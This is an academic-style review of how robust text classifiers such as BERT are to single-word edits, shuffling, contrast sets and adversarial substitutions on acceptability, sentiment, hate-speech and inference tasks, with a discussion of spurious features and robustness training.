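Most comparisons between hate-speech and sentiment classifiers have to combine separate experiments, but Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) compared the two directly in *Single Word Change is All You Need*. They fine-tuned BERT on four datasets and measured how often changing a single word would change a correct answer.

The measure ρ is calculated over every pairing of a correctly classified text with a word from the classifier's vocabulary. A pair is stable if the classifier gives the same answer no matter which single word of the text the vocabulary word replaces, and ρ is the percentage of pairs that are stable.

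| Task | Average length in words | ρ, training texts | ρ, test texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 43 | 91.5 | 90.1 |
| Sentiment, longer film reviews | 32 | 86.4 | 77.2 |
| Sentiment, SST-2 | 20 | 74.7 | 76.6 |
| Hate speech | 23 | 72.6 | 71.4 |

Hate speech comes last in both columns, so these results don't support the common idea that hate-speech classifiers are especially stable. The gap is small, however. Trying every replacement takes too long, so the researchers used a search that can overlook some changes and make ρ too high. When they tried every replacement for two of the tasks, ρ was 90.9 for news and 83.8 for the longer reviews, 0.6 and 2.6 points lower than the search had found. The 2.1-point difference between hate speech and SST-2 on training texts is within that range. Their SST-2 classifier was also unusually weak, with 80.6% accuracy on clean text, and a better one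 might have been more stable.

Hate-speech classifiers may score low on ρ because their answers can depend on a single word. Replacing that word with almost anything changes the answer, so nearly all the pairs for that text are unstable. If 27% of posts were like this and the rest never changed, ρ would be about 73. A news story about tennis, by contrast, has many words that reveal its topic, so no single replacement can hide it. Random noise usually misses the crucial word in a hateful post, but ρ covers every position and so always includes it. A hate-speech classifier can therefore do well on random-noise tests and still score low on ρ.

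A low ρ isn't necessarily a fault, because Xu and colleagues compute it without requiring the text's meaning to stay the same. A classifier should change its answer when an edit changes whether a post is hateful, as removing its only slur or adding one may do. CoLA wasn't among the four datasets, so the comparison doesn't extend to acceptability.

Deliberate attacks do far more damage than random noise. Rusert and colleagues reported in 2022 that such attacks can lower the accuracy of these classifiers by more than 50%.

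### When people disagree about the label

Some of these mistakes are disputable because people disagree about what is hateful, as the low agreement between HateXplain's annotators shows. Ramponi and Tonelli's two annotators also disagreed about single words. Both had backgrounds in linguistics and experience with organisations that work against hate speech, and they saw each word in five posts. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.69 at first and 0.83 after they discussed their differences. Some of the remaining disagreements came from ambiguous word fragments, and others from real differences over what a term means.

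Disagreement about what is hateful affects the distinction between cues and features as well as the scores. If two informed people disagree about whether a word is hateful, they will also disagree about whether a classifier should react to it. An annotator from the community may read a post with a reclaimed slur as a joke between friends, while an outsider reads it as abuse. A classifier trained on the outsider's labels can reproduce them and pass every noise test, but still be wrong according to the people it was meant to protect.

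## Experiments that separate surface cues from task-relevant features

To find out whether a hate-speech classifier is reacting to the word "football" or to an attack on women, researchers can remove the suspected cue without changing the correct label, keep the cue but change the correct label, or test the classifier on new texts where the cue doesn't occur. Random perturbation rarely distinguishes between the two explanations.

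The table shows these tests for one suspected cue per task: a lowercase first letter in CoLA, the word "horror" in negative film reviews, and the word "football" in the Waseem tweets. The example texts are invented, except for the CoLA sentence about evidence.

| Task | Test | If the classifier uses the cue | If it uses task-relevant features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | Cue removed: "many evidence was provided" → "Many evidence was provided" | May switch to acceptable | Still unacceptable |
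| Acceptability | Cue stays, meaning or grammar changes: → "much evidence was provided" | Still unacceptable | Switches to acceptable |
| Acceptability | New sentences, all starting with a capital | Accepts most of the bad ones | Score holds |
| Sentiment | Cue removed: "A dull horror film" → "A dull film" | May switch to positive | Still negative |
| Sentiment | Cue stays, meaning changes: → "A gripping horror film" | Still negative | Switches to positive |
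| Sentiment | New reviews, of kitchen appliances | Close to guessing | Score holds |
| Hate speech | Cue removed: "Women are too stupid to discuss football" → "… to discuss politics" | May stop flagging | Still flags |
| Hate speech | Cue stays, meaning changes: → "Women are often the best at discussing football" | Still flags | Stops flagging |
| Hate speech | New hateful posts on other subjects | Misses many | Catches most |

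Real classifiers probably use both kinds of evidence, so their results should fall between the two columns. If the cue stays but the correct answer changes, a classifier that keeps its old answer is over-stable. Ordinary robustness tests keep the original labels, so over-stable classifiers score well on them.

Testing a classifier requires both edits that should preserve the label and edits that should change it. A classifier that always answers "negative" passes every test of the first kind, and a two-class classifier that reverses its answer after any edit passes every test of the second. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, describes both kinds of test.

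### Cues in sentence pairs

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran the most thorough tests of this sort in November 2026, on eight large language models as well as fine-tuned encoders. They found the familiar gap between CoLA and SST-2, but their decisive tests concern natural language inference. In this task, a system decides whether one sentence, the premise, makes another, the hypothesis, true, makes it false or does neither.

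The researchers compared two inference datasets. For MNLI, crowd workers wrote hypotheses to fit each label, and they often put words such as "not" or "never" in the false ones. For ANLI, annotators had to write hypotheses that fooled strong models, which made such cues less likely. The table gives R, the share of a system's advantage over guessing that remained after the researchers deleted every noun.

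| System | MNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 | 43% | 38% |

All the systems that answer directly kept 36–72% on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI. Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, did not follow this pattern, though the researchers tested it on only 400 items per task. The two OLMo models were trained on the same data and have similar scores, so size made little difference.

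The gap may exist because the models had memorised MNLI, which is older and widely copied. OLMo's developers publish its training data, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched an earlier version of that data for 13-word strings from the test items. They found the premises of over 70% of the items in ANLI's first two rounds but only 21% of those in MNLI, the opposite of what we would expect if memorisation explained the gap. They also compared items whose premises they had found with the rest, in 80 combinations of model, dataset and perturbation. Only seven of the differences were statistically clear, and they went in both directions.

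The other possible reason is that MNLI's cues remain when the nouns are lost. To test this, the researchers trained a simple word-based classifier on hypotheses alone. The answer can't be determined without the premise, so any accuracy above the 33% expected from guessing must come from cues. The classifier scored 54% on MNLI and 42–43% on ANLI. The researchers called the items it got right "easy" and checked whether large models kept more of their accuracy on those.

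For OLMo 3 32B, easy items lost 7.5 points less than the others when the nouns were removed, 10.2 points less after a full shuffle and 18.1 points less without the premise. The researchers also tested keeping only nouns and verbs, which removes function words such as "not" and "no". In that test, easy items lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more than the others for the two OLMo models and Qwen, the three large models that had been most robust on MNLI.

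That last edit also removes adjectives, numerals and much else, so the reversal doesn't show that negation is responsible. In the paper's full results, restoring the adverbs raised R by 19 to 24 points on MNLI but by only 1 to 5 on ANLI, across four open models. Taggers usually class "not" and "never" as adverbs. Restoring the adjectives instead raised R by 16 to 19 points on MNLI and 5 to 15 on ANLI. Adverbs therefore mattered mainly on MNLI, which is known for its negation cues.

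The pattern was much weaker in the models available only through a provider. Without the nouns, GPT-4o even lost 9.2 points more on easy MNLI items than on the others. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis can't rule out that these models had memorised MNLI, because nobody outside the companies knows what data the models were trained on.

To remove that doubt, the researchers built new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models that were not being tested wrote most of the hypotheses, some in MNLI's style and some under instructions to avoid its best-known cues. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items, and the researchers kept only those where the volunteers' labels matched the intended one. This left 368 items: 168 in MNLI's style, 148 written to avoid those cues, and 52 pairs taken from successive versions of the same articles.

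With the nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their advantage on the MNLI-style items (50–75%) than on the items without cues (37–57%). With only nouns and verbs left, all seven models tested kept less of it on the MNLI-style items (42–59%) than on the items without cues (62–74%). No model could have memorised these items, so the cues are a better explanation than memorisation. However, the eight results are not independent, because every model was tested on the same few hundred items. The items without cues also have longer hypotheses, and most items had only one annotator.

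The models used more than cues, since they were right on 93–98% of intact items that had no cues. A model may therefore be able to draw an inference properly and still fall back on a cue when the text is damaged.

A benchmark can also be stable because models can answer from what they learned in training. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with supporting passages, five models kept 64–89% of their advantage over guessing on yes/no questions when given none of the passages. A classifier given only the wording of the questions did no better than always choosing the most common answer, so the five models were probably using medical knowledge.

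Applying these results to acceptability, sentiment and hate speech is an extrapolation. Inference is unusually well suited to this kind of test because half of the input, taken alone, should not help predict the label. Film reviews have no such half, so a simple classifier that gets one right from the word "dreadful" may have used valid evidence. CoLA would have few easy items to compare, because word-based classifiers do little better than guessing on it. Hate speech is the best candidate for a similar experiment, since researchers could split posts by whether topic words such as "football" predict their labels.

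### Film reviews with the opposite verdict

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) tested more directly what happens when the correct sentiment label changes. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, they paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of about 2,500 IMDb reviews while keeping each review coherent and changing no more than necessary. One worker turned "one of the worst ever scenes" into "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Others added sarcastic quotation marks or changed an adjective.

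The researchers trained several classifiers on original reviews, revised reviews or both. The table gives accuracy for BERT and for a support vector machine (SVM), which here adds up word weights.

| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
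| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 3,400, half of them revised | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 19,000 original | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |

A classifier that ignores the edits is a more useful baseline for the SVM's 51% than random guessing, which Kaushik and colleagues use. Every label has been reversed, so such a classifier would be right on the revised reviews exactly when it was wrong on the originals. If they ignored the edits, the SVM would score 20% and BERT about 13%. Both did better, BERT by a wide margin.

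The SVM had learned some surface cues, with "horror" and "script" among its strongest negative words and "romantic" among its strongest positive ones. The editors left these words in place, so they appeared in both the positive and negative versions of the same review. After training on both versions, the SVM no longer treated these words as signs of sentiment.

A further experiment tested how much classifiers could learn from the text that editors left unchanged. The researchers removed every edited passage from the training reviews, leaving text that fit either a positive or a negative verdict, and tested on intact reviews. The SVM still reached 57.8% accuracy, but BERT got 49.2%. BERT's failure is only weak evidence that it doesn't use cues in the unchanged text, because the training reviews were few and all had passages missing.

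BERT lost far more accuracy on edited inference items than on edited film reviews. After training on 500,000 pairs from SNLI, an older inference dataset, it classified 90.4% of the original pairs correctly, but only 54.3% of pairs with a rewritten premise. On film reviews, its accuracy fell by about five points. The same model can therefore depend heavily on surface cues in one task and much less in another.

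BERT's success on the edited reviews doesn't prove that it understands how words combine. An SVM trained on revised reviews scored 91.2% on other revised reviews, so adding up word weights is nearly enough to classify them when the weights are learned from such reviews. The experiment can detect whether a model relies on the word "horror", but it is much worse at detecting whether a model simply counts opinion words.

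Text from other sources can be used to test classifiers without the old cues. Kaushik and colleagues compared BERT trained on 3,400 original reviews with BERT trained on the mixed set of the same size. The mixed set raised accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon product reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets, and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. The version trained only on originals had apparently learned something specific to film reviews, but its accuracy was still at least 79.3% on each of the other sources.

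Minimal edits may not be the best training material. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) generated freer rewrites that reversed the sentiment, and these sometimes improved classifiers more than hand-made edits did. For diagnosis, though, small edits have the advantage of leaving most of the suspected cues in place.

### Contrast sets and over-stability

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner et al., 2020) turned this idea into a general testing method. A contrast set consists of a few close variants of one test item, usually with a different correct answer from the original. Experts, preferably the people who built the dataset, write the variants by hand and, unlike adversarial attackers, don't check a model's answers as they write.

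"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" presents contrast sets for ten datasets, made by slightly editing test examples, usually to change the correct label. They include 488 pairs of IMDb reviews. BERT's accuracy was 93.8% on the original reviews and 84.2% on the edited ones. People scored 94.3% and 93.9% on a sample, so the edited reviews were not noticeably harder for them to classify. BERT's contrast consistency, the share of sets in which it classified every version correctly, including the original, was 77.8%.

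These figures allow an estimate of over-stability. Each edit reversed the label, so a classifier that gives both versions the same answer must be right about exactly one. BERT made at least one mistake in 22.2% of the pairs. Its error rates on the two versions, 6.2% and 15.8%, add up to nearly the same figure, 22.0%, so it got both versions wrong in almost no pairs. It therefore gave both versions the same answer in about 22% of the pairs. A classifier that ignored every edit would have a consistency of 0%.

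BERT's over-stability on IMDb is limited but far from negligible, and an average robustness score would not show it. Single negations are probably harder, as the FLUKE results suggest. But the best models in later tests by Gupta and colleagues did nearly as well on edited reviews as on ordinary ones.

Researchers could measure over-stability in acceptability classifiers with the natural contrast sets in CoLA, such as its two versions of "Betsy buttered the toast", provided that neither sentence was in the training data. They could test hate-speech classifiers the same way with HateCheck's pairs of hateful and harmless posts.

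A good result on a contrast set is weaker evidence than a bad one. Gardner and colleagues say the method can show that a model has failed but can't confirm that it has succeeded, because experts can't write every possible variant. A good result is even weaker evidence if the model was trained on similar edits. *From Superficial Patterns to Semantic Understanding* (Petrov, 2025), a small study of inference, reports that training a model on a fifth of the label-changing edits raised its accuracy on such edits from 74.9% to 90.7%. A program generated all the edits, so the model may have partly learned patterns specific to that program.

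### Which words the prediction depends on

Another approach is attribution, which estimates how much each word of a text contributed to the classifier's prediction. In January 2026 Mihaila and colleagues published LIME-LLM, an attribution method that they tested on BERT classifiers for CoLA, SST-2 and HateXplain. Their experiment is one of the few to cover all three tasks.

The method uses a language model to replace different sets of words in each text, creating 20 versions, and runs BERT on each version. It then fits a linear model that predicts BERT's output based on which of the original words remain. A word's weight in the linear model is its attribution.

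The researchers compared these weights with the words that people had marked as the reasons for a label. The scores below are AUROCs, the probability that a marked word gets a higher attribution than an unmarked one, so chance is 0.5. Integrated Gradients is an older method that needs access to the classifier's internals.

| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, which deletes words | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
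| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

The ranking in the bottom row is too fragile to show that BERT uses the right words most often for sentiment and least often for acceptability. When Mihaila and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to fill the gaps, SST-2 and CoLA both scored 0.578, although the classifiers and the texts were the same. Each task had only 50 texts, and the people who marked them didn't fully agree.

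The low scores for ordinary LIME are also odd. An AUROC of 0.255 is well below chance, and reversing the ranking would give 0.745, higher than anything in the table. LIME's weights on CoLA must therefore contain some information about the marked words, but they tend to rank those words below the unmarked ones. The low scores may have more to do with broken test sentences, or with the sign of the weights, than with what BERT learned.

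The researchers included only texts that BERT had classified correctly, although a misleading cue is easiest to see when it causes an error. They also left out acceptable CoLA sentences and normal HateXplain posts, so the experiment can't show why a classifier flags a harmless post about Muslims. Acceptability is also harder to study this way because the fault may be a missing word, which nobody can highlight.

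Attribution is most useful for finding surface cues that a classifier may rely on. If a hate-speech classifier gives great weight to full stops, removing them would show whether its predictions change. But a classifier doesn't necessarily work as people do just because its attributions match the words people mark as important. "Dreadful" may get a high attribution whether it describes the film or a villain, so the score can't establish whether BERT distinguishes the two uses. LIME-LLM also tends to mask words that already look important, and the replacements depend on how the language model represents the task. Mihaila and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations are approximations and don't guarantee a causal account.

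### Can one word be a legitimate feature?

All these tests require someone to decide which features count as cues, and researchers disagree about this. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues take the strictest position in *Competency Problems* (2021), arguing that in any task requiring language understanding, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. "Amazing" can appear in a negated sentence, a metaphor or a sarcastic remark, so a competent reader never decides the label from that word alone.

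They call a task a competency problem if no single feature changes the probability of any label:

$$p(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{\text{number of labels}} \quad \text{for every feature } x_i$$

Real datasets deviate from this because of how people write and collect texts. Suppose someone gathering reviews discards each negative one containing "amazing" with probability $r$ and draws another. The probability that a review with "amazing" is positive then becomes $1/(2-r)$, however many reviews they collect. This is 0.5 without any discarding and 0.67 when $r$ is 0.5.

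More data also makes small deviations easier to detect. For a task with two labels, the test statistic for a word that occurs $n$ times, and has the positive label in a share $\hat{p}$ of those cases, is

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - 0.5}{\sqrt{0.25/n}}$$

If the share is 55%, $z$ is 1 after 100 occurrences but 10 after 10,000. By this standard, a large set of film reviews will contain many spurious words.

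The argument also applies to contrast sets. Gardner and colleagues found about as many single-word correlations in the edited IMDb reviews as in the originals. They attribute this to every edit having reversed the label, and recommend that only about half of the edits do so. This fits the SVM's success on revised reviews, where individual words were still highly informative about the label.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this standard treats very different words alike. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may predict a positive review, if reviewers happen to like pizza. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" normally leaves the sentiment unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" can reverse it. Only "pizza" is spurious in the causal sense, because the label doesn't depend on it. The correlation between "pizza" and positive reviews is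 also more likely to break in new texts, since reviewers who dislike pizza are easier to imagine than reviewers who use "amazing" as a criticism.

Eisenstein uses a small artificial grammar to show how hard the strict standard is to meet. Suppose positive and negative reviews are equally common, and 90% of each state their opinion directly ("was delicious", "was disappointing") while 10% negate the opposite opinion ("wasn't disappointing", "wasn't delicious"). A positive adjective then goes with a positive review 90% of the time. The standard requires that neither the adjective nor the negation predict the label, so half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones would have to use negation. People don't write like that, and Eisenstein doesn't think this alone makes a dataset biased.

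The causal test can't fully separate harmful correlations from legitimate ones either. In the same grammar, changing "was" to "wasn't" reverses the label just as changing the adjective does, so both count as legitimate under the test. Yet researchers first became worried about inference datasets because "not" predicted contradiction so well. Eisenstein concludes that identifying harmful correlations requires knowledge of the task, such as knowing that the sentiment of a film review shouldn't depend on who acted in the film.

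*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of spurious feature. The label doesn't depend on the first kind, such as "pizza". It does depend on the second kind, such as negation, but they can't determine it alone. The paper describes the second kind as more common in language tasks. "Horror" and "football" are examples of the first kind, and "dreadful", slurs and the names of groups are examples of the second. A classifier can reasonably be trained to ignore "football", but training it to ignore "dreadful" would be a mistake.

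Much of the disagreement is about what the classifier is for. Gardner and colleagues accept that relying on "amazing" is sensible if the only goal is to predict film-review sentiment accurately, but they object to treating that accuracy as evidence of understanding. On their view, SST-2 is a poor test of understanding because a classifier can do well on it without word order. CoLA is much closer to a competency problem, since classifiers that ignore word order score almost nothing on it. CoLA, the task with the most fragile scores, therefore offers the fewest single-word shortcuts.

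## Training data, model size and robustness training as causes

Apart from their tasks, CoLA and SST-2 differ in size, label balance and sentence length, and any of these differences could make a CoLA classifier more fragile. CoLA has 8,551 training examples, while SST-2 has about 67,000. About 70% of CoLA's sentences have the same label, while SST-2 is roughly balanced. CoLA's sentences have a median length of about seven words, compared with an average of about 20 for SST-2 reviews.

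### Size, balance and length

Small datasets seem to produce less consistent classifiers. *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning* (2023) compared models fine-tuned with 20 random seeds and found that they varied less on SST-2 than on three smaller datasets, including CoLA. But it measured variation between training runs, not robustness to perturbation, and the datasets differed in task as well as size.

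RTE and MRPC, two other GLUE tasks, have smaller training sets than CoLA, with about 2,500 and 3,700 examples. MRPC is also about as unbalanced as CoLA, since 68% of its examples are paraphrases. Yet classifiers for both tasks kept at least 75% accuracy in Pham and colleagues' shuffling test, while accuracy on CoLA fell to 51%. A small, unbalanced training set is therefore not enough to cause a drop like CoLA's.

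*The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations* (2020) varied the amount of training data on a single task, deciding which noun a pronoun refers to. RoBERTa fine-tuned on just 2,558 examples did far better on perturbed items than RoBERTa without fine-tuning. CoLA has over three times as many examples, though judging acceptability may require more data than resolving pronouns.

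Pham and colleagues' classifiers called shuffled sentences unacceptable, although class imbalance would normally push an uncertain classifier towards the more common label, which in CoLA is "acceptable". Imbalance does make the drop in performance look somewhat larger. If a perturbation ruins half of the acceptable sentences, a perfect judge scored against the original labels gets a Matthews correlation of 0.48 when 70% of the original sentences are acceptable, and 0.58 when the classes are balanced.

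Text length matters most when the number of edits is fixed. Deleting one word removes 14% of a seven-word sentence but 5% of a 20-word review, so dropping the first word is a harsher test on CoLA. Moradi and Samwald capped the number of edits per text, which can also damage short texts proportionally more. But CoLA classifiers lose most of their score even when the damage grows with text length, as with a full shuffle or a 10% chance of changing each character.

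Short sentences may even protect the CoLA score. If each word has a 10% chance of damage and one damaged word makes a sentence unacceptable, a seven-word sentence has a 48% chance of staying acceptable, compared with 12% for a 20-word sentence. In sentiment classification, longer texts help instead, because a long review has more opinion words that might survive. The robustness gap between the two tasks could therefore be smaller on short texts than on long ones.

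Researchers could remove all three differences by fine-tuning a sentiment classifier on 8,551 short reviews, 70% of them positive, but none of the GLUE experiments described so far did this. Pham and colleagues balanced the classes only in the test data. The studies below that used the same amount of training data for every task did not include acceptability.

### Predicting robustness from the training data

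Dang, Le and Le (2024), in *A Curious Case of Searching for the Correlation between Training Data*, tried to predict a classifier's robustness from its training data alone. They drew 500 datasets of about 900 training texts each from nine collections of news, reviews, questions and other texts. They fine-tuned a classifier on each dataset and attacked it with four methods that alter characters or words. They then averaged the attack success rates, meaning the share of correct answers that an attack turns into errors.

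They then trained simple statistical models to predict that rate from 13 features of the training data. Five of the features describe embeddings, which are vectors that lie close together when texts have similar meanings.

| Aspect of the training data | Features |
|---|---|
| Embeddings | Distance between classes, Fisher's discriminant ratio, Calinski-Harabasz index, Davies-Bouldin index, number of clusters |
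| Labels | Skewness, peakedness, number of classes |
| Difficulty | Error rate of a small character-based network |
| Length and vocabulary | Average, shortest and longest text, number of unique tokens |

The most influential features included the number of unique tokens, Fisher's discriminant ratio and the Calinski-Harabasz index. The last two compare the distance between classes with the spread within them. Classifiers were harder to attack if they were trained on a more varied vocabulary, and easier if they had more classes.

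The effect of class separation is unclear. The paper reports that well-separated classes make a classifier more vulnerable, but it also attributes the weakness of classifiers with many labels to overlap between classes. It associates sparser embeddings with greater robustness, whereas Dang and colleagues say in their conference poster that denser embeddings make models more robust.

The table gives R² for predictions on collections that were not used to fit the statistical models. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

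| Statistical model | BERT, same collections | BERT, new collections | RoBERTa, same collections | RoBERTa, new collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Linear regression | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.14 |

The random forest's predictions for new collections were off by only about 4.5 percentage points on average. But the nine collections include two versions each of the Amazon and Yelp reviews, so a "new" collection could closely resemble one used in training. Predictions were less accurate for a new classifier. When Dang and colleagues used results from three models to predict those of a fourth, R² ranged from 0.62 to 0.81.

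All the training sets are the same size, so the study can't show whether CoLA's size affects robustness. It also includes no acceptability or hate-speech data. Its vocabulary result may still be relevant to CoLA. A sample of 900 seven-word sentences contains about 6,300 words, compared with about 18,000 in 900 reviews of 20 words, so CoLA samples would probably have fewer unique tokens. In the tasks the study covers, fewer unique tokens correlated with weaker robustness, but Dang and colleagues leave the question of causes to later work.

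### Perturbations that models learn to recognise

In *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations* (2021), Zhang, Pan and colleagues investigated why a classifier copes better with some perturbations than with others. They hypothesised that a perturbation does more harm if the model can easily learn to recognise it. To control for dataset size and class balance, they used two sentiment datasets and one of duplicate questions, each with 50,000 examples and balanced classes. They trained every model for the same number of steps.

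To measure this, they discarded the real labels and gave each text a 0 or 1 at random. They perturbed a share $p$ of the training texts labelled 1 and trained a model to predict the labels. The perturbation was the only difference between the two groups, so the model could do better than chance only by recognising it. The learnability of the perturbation is

$$\text{learnability} = A_{\text{perturbed}} - A_{\text{original}}$$

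where both terms are the model's accuracy on test texts labelled 1, with and without the perturbation. When $p$ was 1, every model learned to recognise every perturbation. The differences appeared when $p$ was small, so the researchers combined results for eight values from 0.001 to 1.

In tests of eight perturbations on BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and an older recurrent network, the rank correlation between learnability (how easily a model learns to recognise a perturbation) and robustness was −0.64 on IMDb, −0.82 on Yelp and −0.70 on duplicate questions. On IMDb, the most learnable perturbation on average was replacing letters with digits, as in "qui3t". Shuffled words had a learnability of 1.77 for BERT but only 0.59 for the recurrent network, which had no pre-training. Learning normal word order in pre-training may make shuffled words easier to recognise.

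Learnability can't explain the gap between tasks by itself. It is measured without the real labels, so BERT should find shuffling about as easy to recognise in reviews as in CoLA sentences of similar length. But fine-tuning teaches the model to use that information differently in each task. In CoLA, missing and misplaced words are good evidence that a sentence is unacceptable, so recognising shuffling can lead the model to change its answer. In film reviews, they are little help in judging whether the writer liked the film.

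### Larger models

Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned ten models with 110 million to 2.7 billion parameters to detect hate speech, political bias and gender bias, using 600 training texts with balanced classes for each task. They then attacked the models by replacing words with near-synonyms. Averaged over the models, the attacks succeeded 44% of the time on hate speech, 47% on political bias and 48% on gender bias. These tasks are much more alike than grammar and sentiment are, so the small differences don't show that equal training data would close the gap with CoLA.

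Larger models were not consistently harder to attack. Averaged over the three tasks, attacks succeeded 47% of the time against BERT-base, 49% against BERT-large and 41% against both sizes of RoBERTa. The rates were 50% for Phi-2 and 56% for Gemma 2B, the two largest models. The researchers trained only a small set of added parameters in these two, which may also have affected their robustness.

More training data didn't reliably improve robustness either. Models first trained on 12,000 texts from a related task were often more accurate, but attacks on them usually succeeded more often. For the smallest GPT-2 model on the gender bias task, accuracy rose from 76% to 79% and the attack success rate rose from 40% to 48%.

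Comparisons of large language models also depend on how researchers measure the drop in performance. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, replacing words with synonyms in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, lowered Gemma 3's score by 2.7 points with 1 billion parameters and 9.5 points with 27 billion. But the larger model started with a much higher score, and the versions with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters all kept between 80% and 82% of their margin above the 25% expected from guessing. Size also made little difference between the two OLMo models in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's inference tests, and Otmakhova and colleagues found that larger size helps only against surface changes.

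Errors in instructions can also cause large language models to make mistakes. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, altered the instruction, for example by misspelling "Evaluate", but not the sentences to be classified. They searched for the edits that most harmed the performance of Llama 3 8B and the much smaller Flan-T5 Large. On average, the models lost 10% of their accuracy on CoLA and 13% on SST-2, so acceptability was no longer the more fragile task.

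This test avoids the problem of changed labels, because damaging the instruction can't make a CoLA sentence ungrammatical. The result suggests that the collapse under ordinary perturbations depends on damage to the sentences themselves. It doesn't show that models are more robust on CoLA, because the test measures accuracy, and guessing the more common label scores higher on CoLA.

Llama 3 lost 19% of its accuracy and Flan-T5 lost 6%, so the larger model was again less robust. Flan-T5's training on instructions for many standard tasks may matter more for its robustness than its size.

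### Training on noisy text

Noise in the training data does little harm to sentiment classifiers as long as the labels are right. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (April 2026) corrupted 20%, 30% or 40% of the training data in one of three ways. The table gives accuracy on clean Yelp reviews after training with 40% of the data corrupted.

| Training reviews | GPT-2 | Qwen2-0.5B | Llama-2-7B |
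|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.3% | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| With typos | 90.9% | 94.2% | 94.1% |
| With grammar errors | 91.4% | 94.3% | 93.8% |
| With reversed labels | 75.5% | 57.7% | 85.1% |

The typos and grammar errors changed accuracy by less than half a point at every level. The grammar errors included swapping "is" and "are" or writing "a apple", which rarely affects whether a review is positive. All the test reviews were clean, so the results show that the models can learn from noisy text, but not whether learning from it makes them more robust to it.

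Those same grammar errors, harmless in sentiment training, would produce wrong labels in an acceptability dataset. If a researcher changes "The dogs are barking" to "The dogs is barking" and keeps the label "acceptable", the classifier learns to accept an agreement error. Editing 40% of CoLA's training sentences this way could mislabel about 28% of the training set, since 70% of the sentences start out acceptable. Label noise did by far the most damage in the Yelp experiment.

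When Talman and colleagues trained RoBERTa on CoLA sentences with the verbs deleted, its robustness score improved, but it became much worse at classifying normal sentences.

### Why robustness training suits some tasks better

Robustness training usually means adding perturbed copies of the training texts with their original labels. In an early test, *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) added film reviews that had fooled BERT to its training data, and the retrained model was harder to attack. Zhang and colleagues found that training on a perturbation helps most when the perturbation is easy to learn. Across their three datasets, the rank correlation between learnability and the gain from this training ranged from 0.75 to 0.85.

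Training a model to resist one kind of edit doesn't always protect it against others. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that training on swapped words or characters protected search and reward models against similar swaps, but often did little against inserted text. In *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets* (2023), results for negation were negatively correlated with results for the other perturbations. A model that learns to ignore small changes may also ignore an added "not".

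Results for hate speech are mixed. Turbal and colleagues trained BERT on their three bias-detection tasks in turn, with and without adversarial examples making up 10% of the training data. After the last task, training with adversarial examples had reduced the attack success rate on gender bias from 33% to 26% but raised it on hate speech from 22% to 25%.

Training on edits that change the correct label can improve robustness more than training on edits that preserve it. *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification* (2022) compared the two in models trained on only ten examples per class. Label-changing edits improved robustness to attack by 4% on average, while label-preserving edits reduced it by 1%. The sentiment models were an exception, becoming more accurate with the added data but no harder to attack.

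For acceptability, researchers would need to relabel each damaged sentence or use a separate "invalid" label, as Al-Negheimish and colleagues did for shuffled text. Correcting the input before classifying it has a similar problem. Agrawal and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy by having a model correct the damaged instructions first. But a model that corrected "The children has eaten the bread" would remove the error that an acceptability classifier should detect.

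Misspelling is the one perturbation that ordinary robustness training could help an acceptability classifier handle, if the application tolerates typos and the training data excludes those that change the grammar. Training data for sentiment and hate-speech classifiers needs similar checks. Deleting "not" from "not a dull film" while keeping the label "positive" teaches a sentiment classifier to treat "dull" as praise, and a hate-speech classifier can learn to flag harmless text if a post is still labeled hateful after its only slur is deleted.
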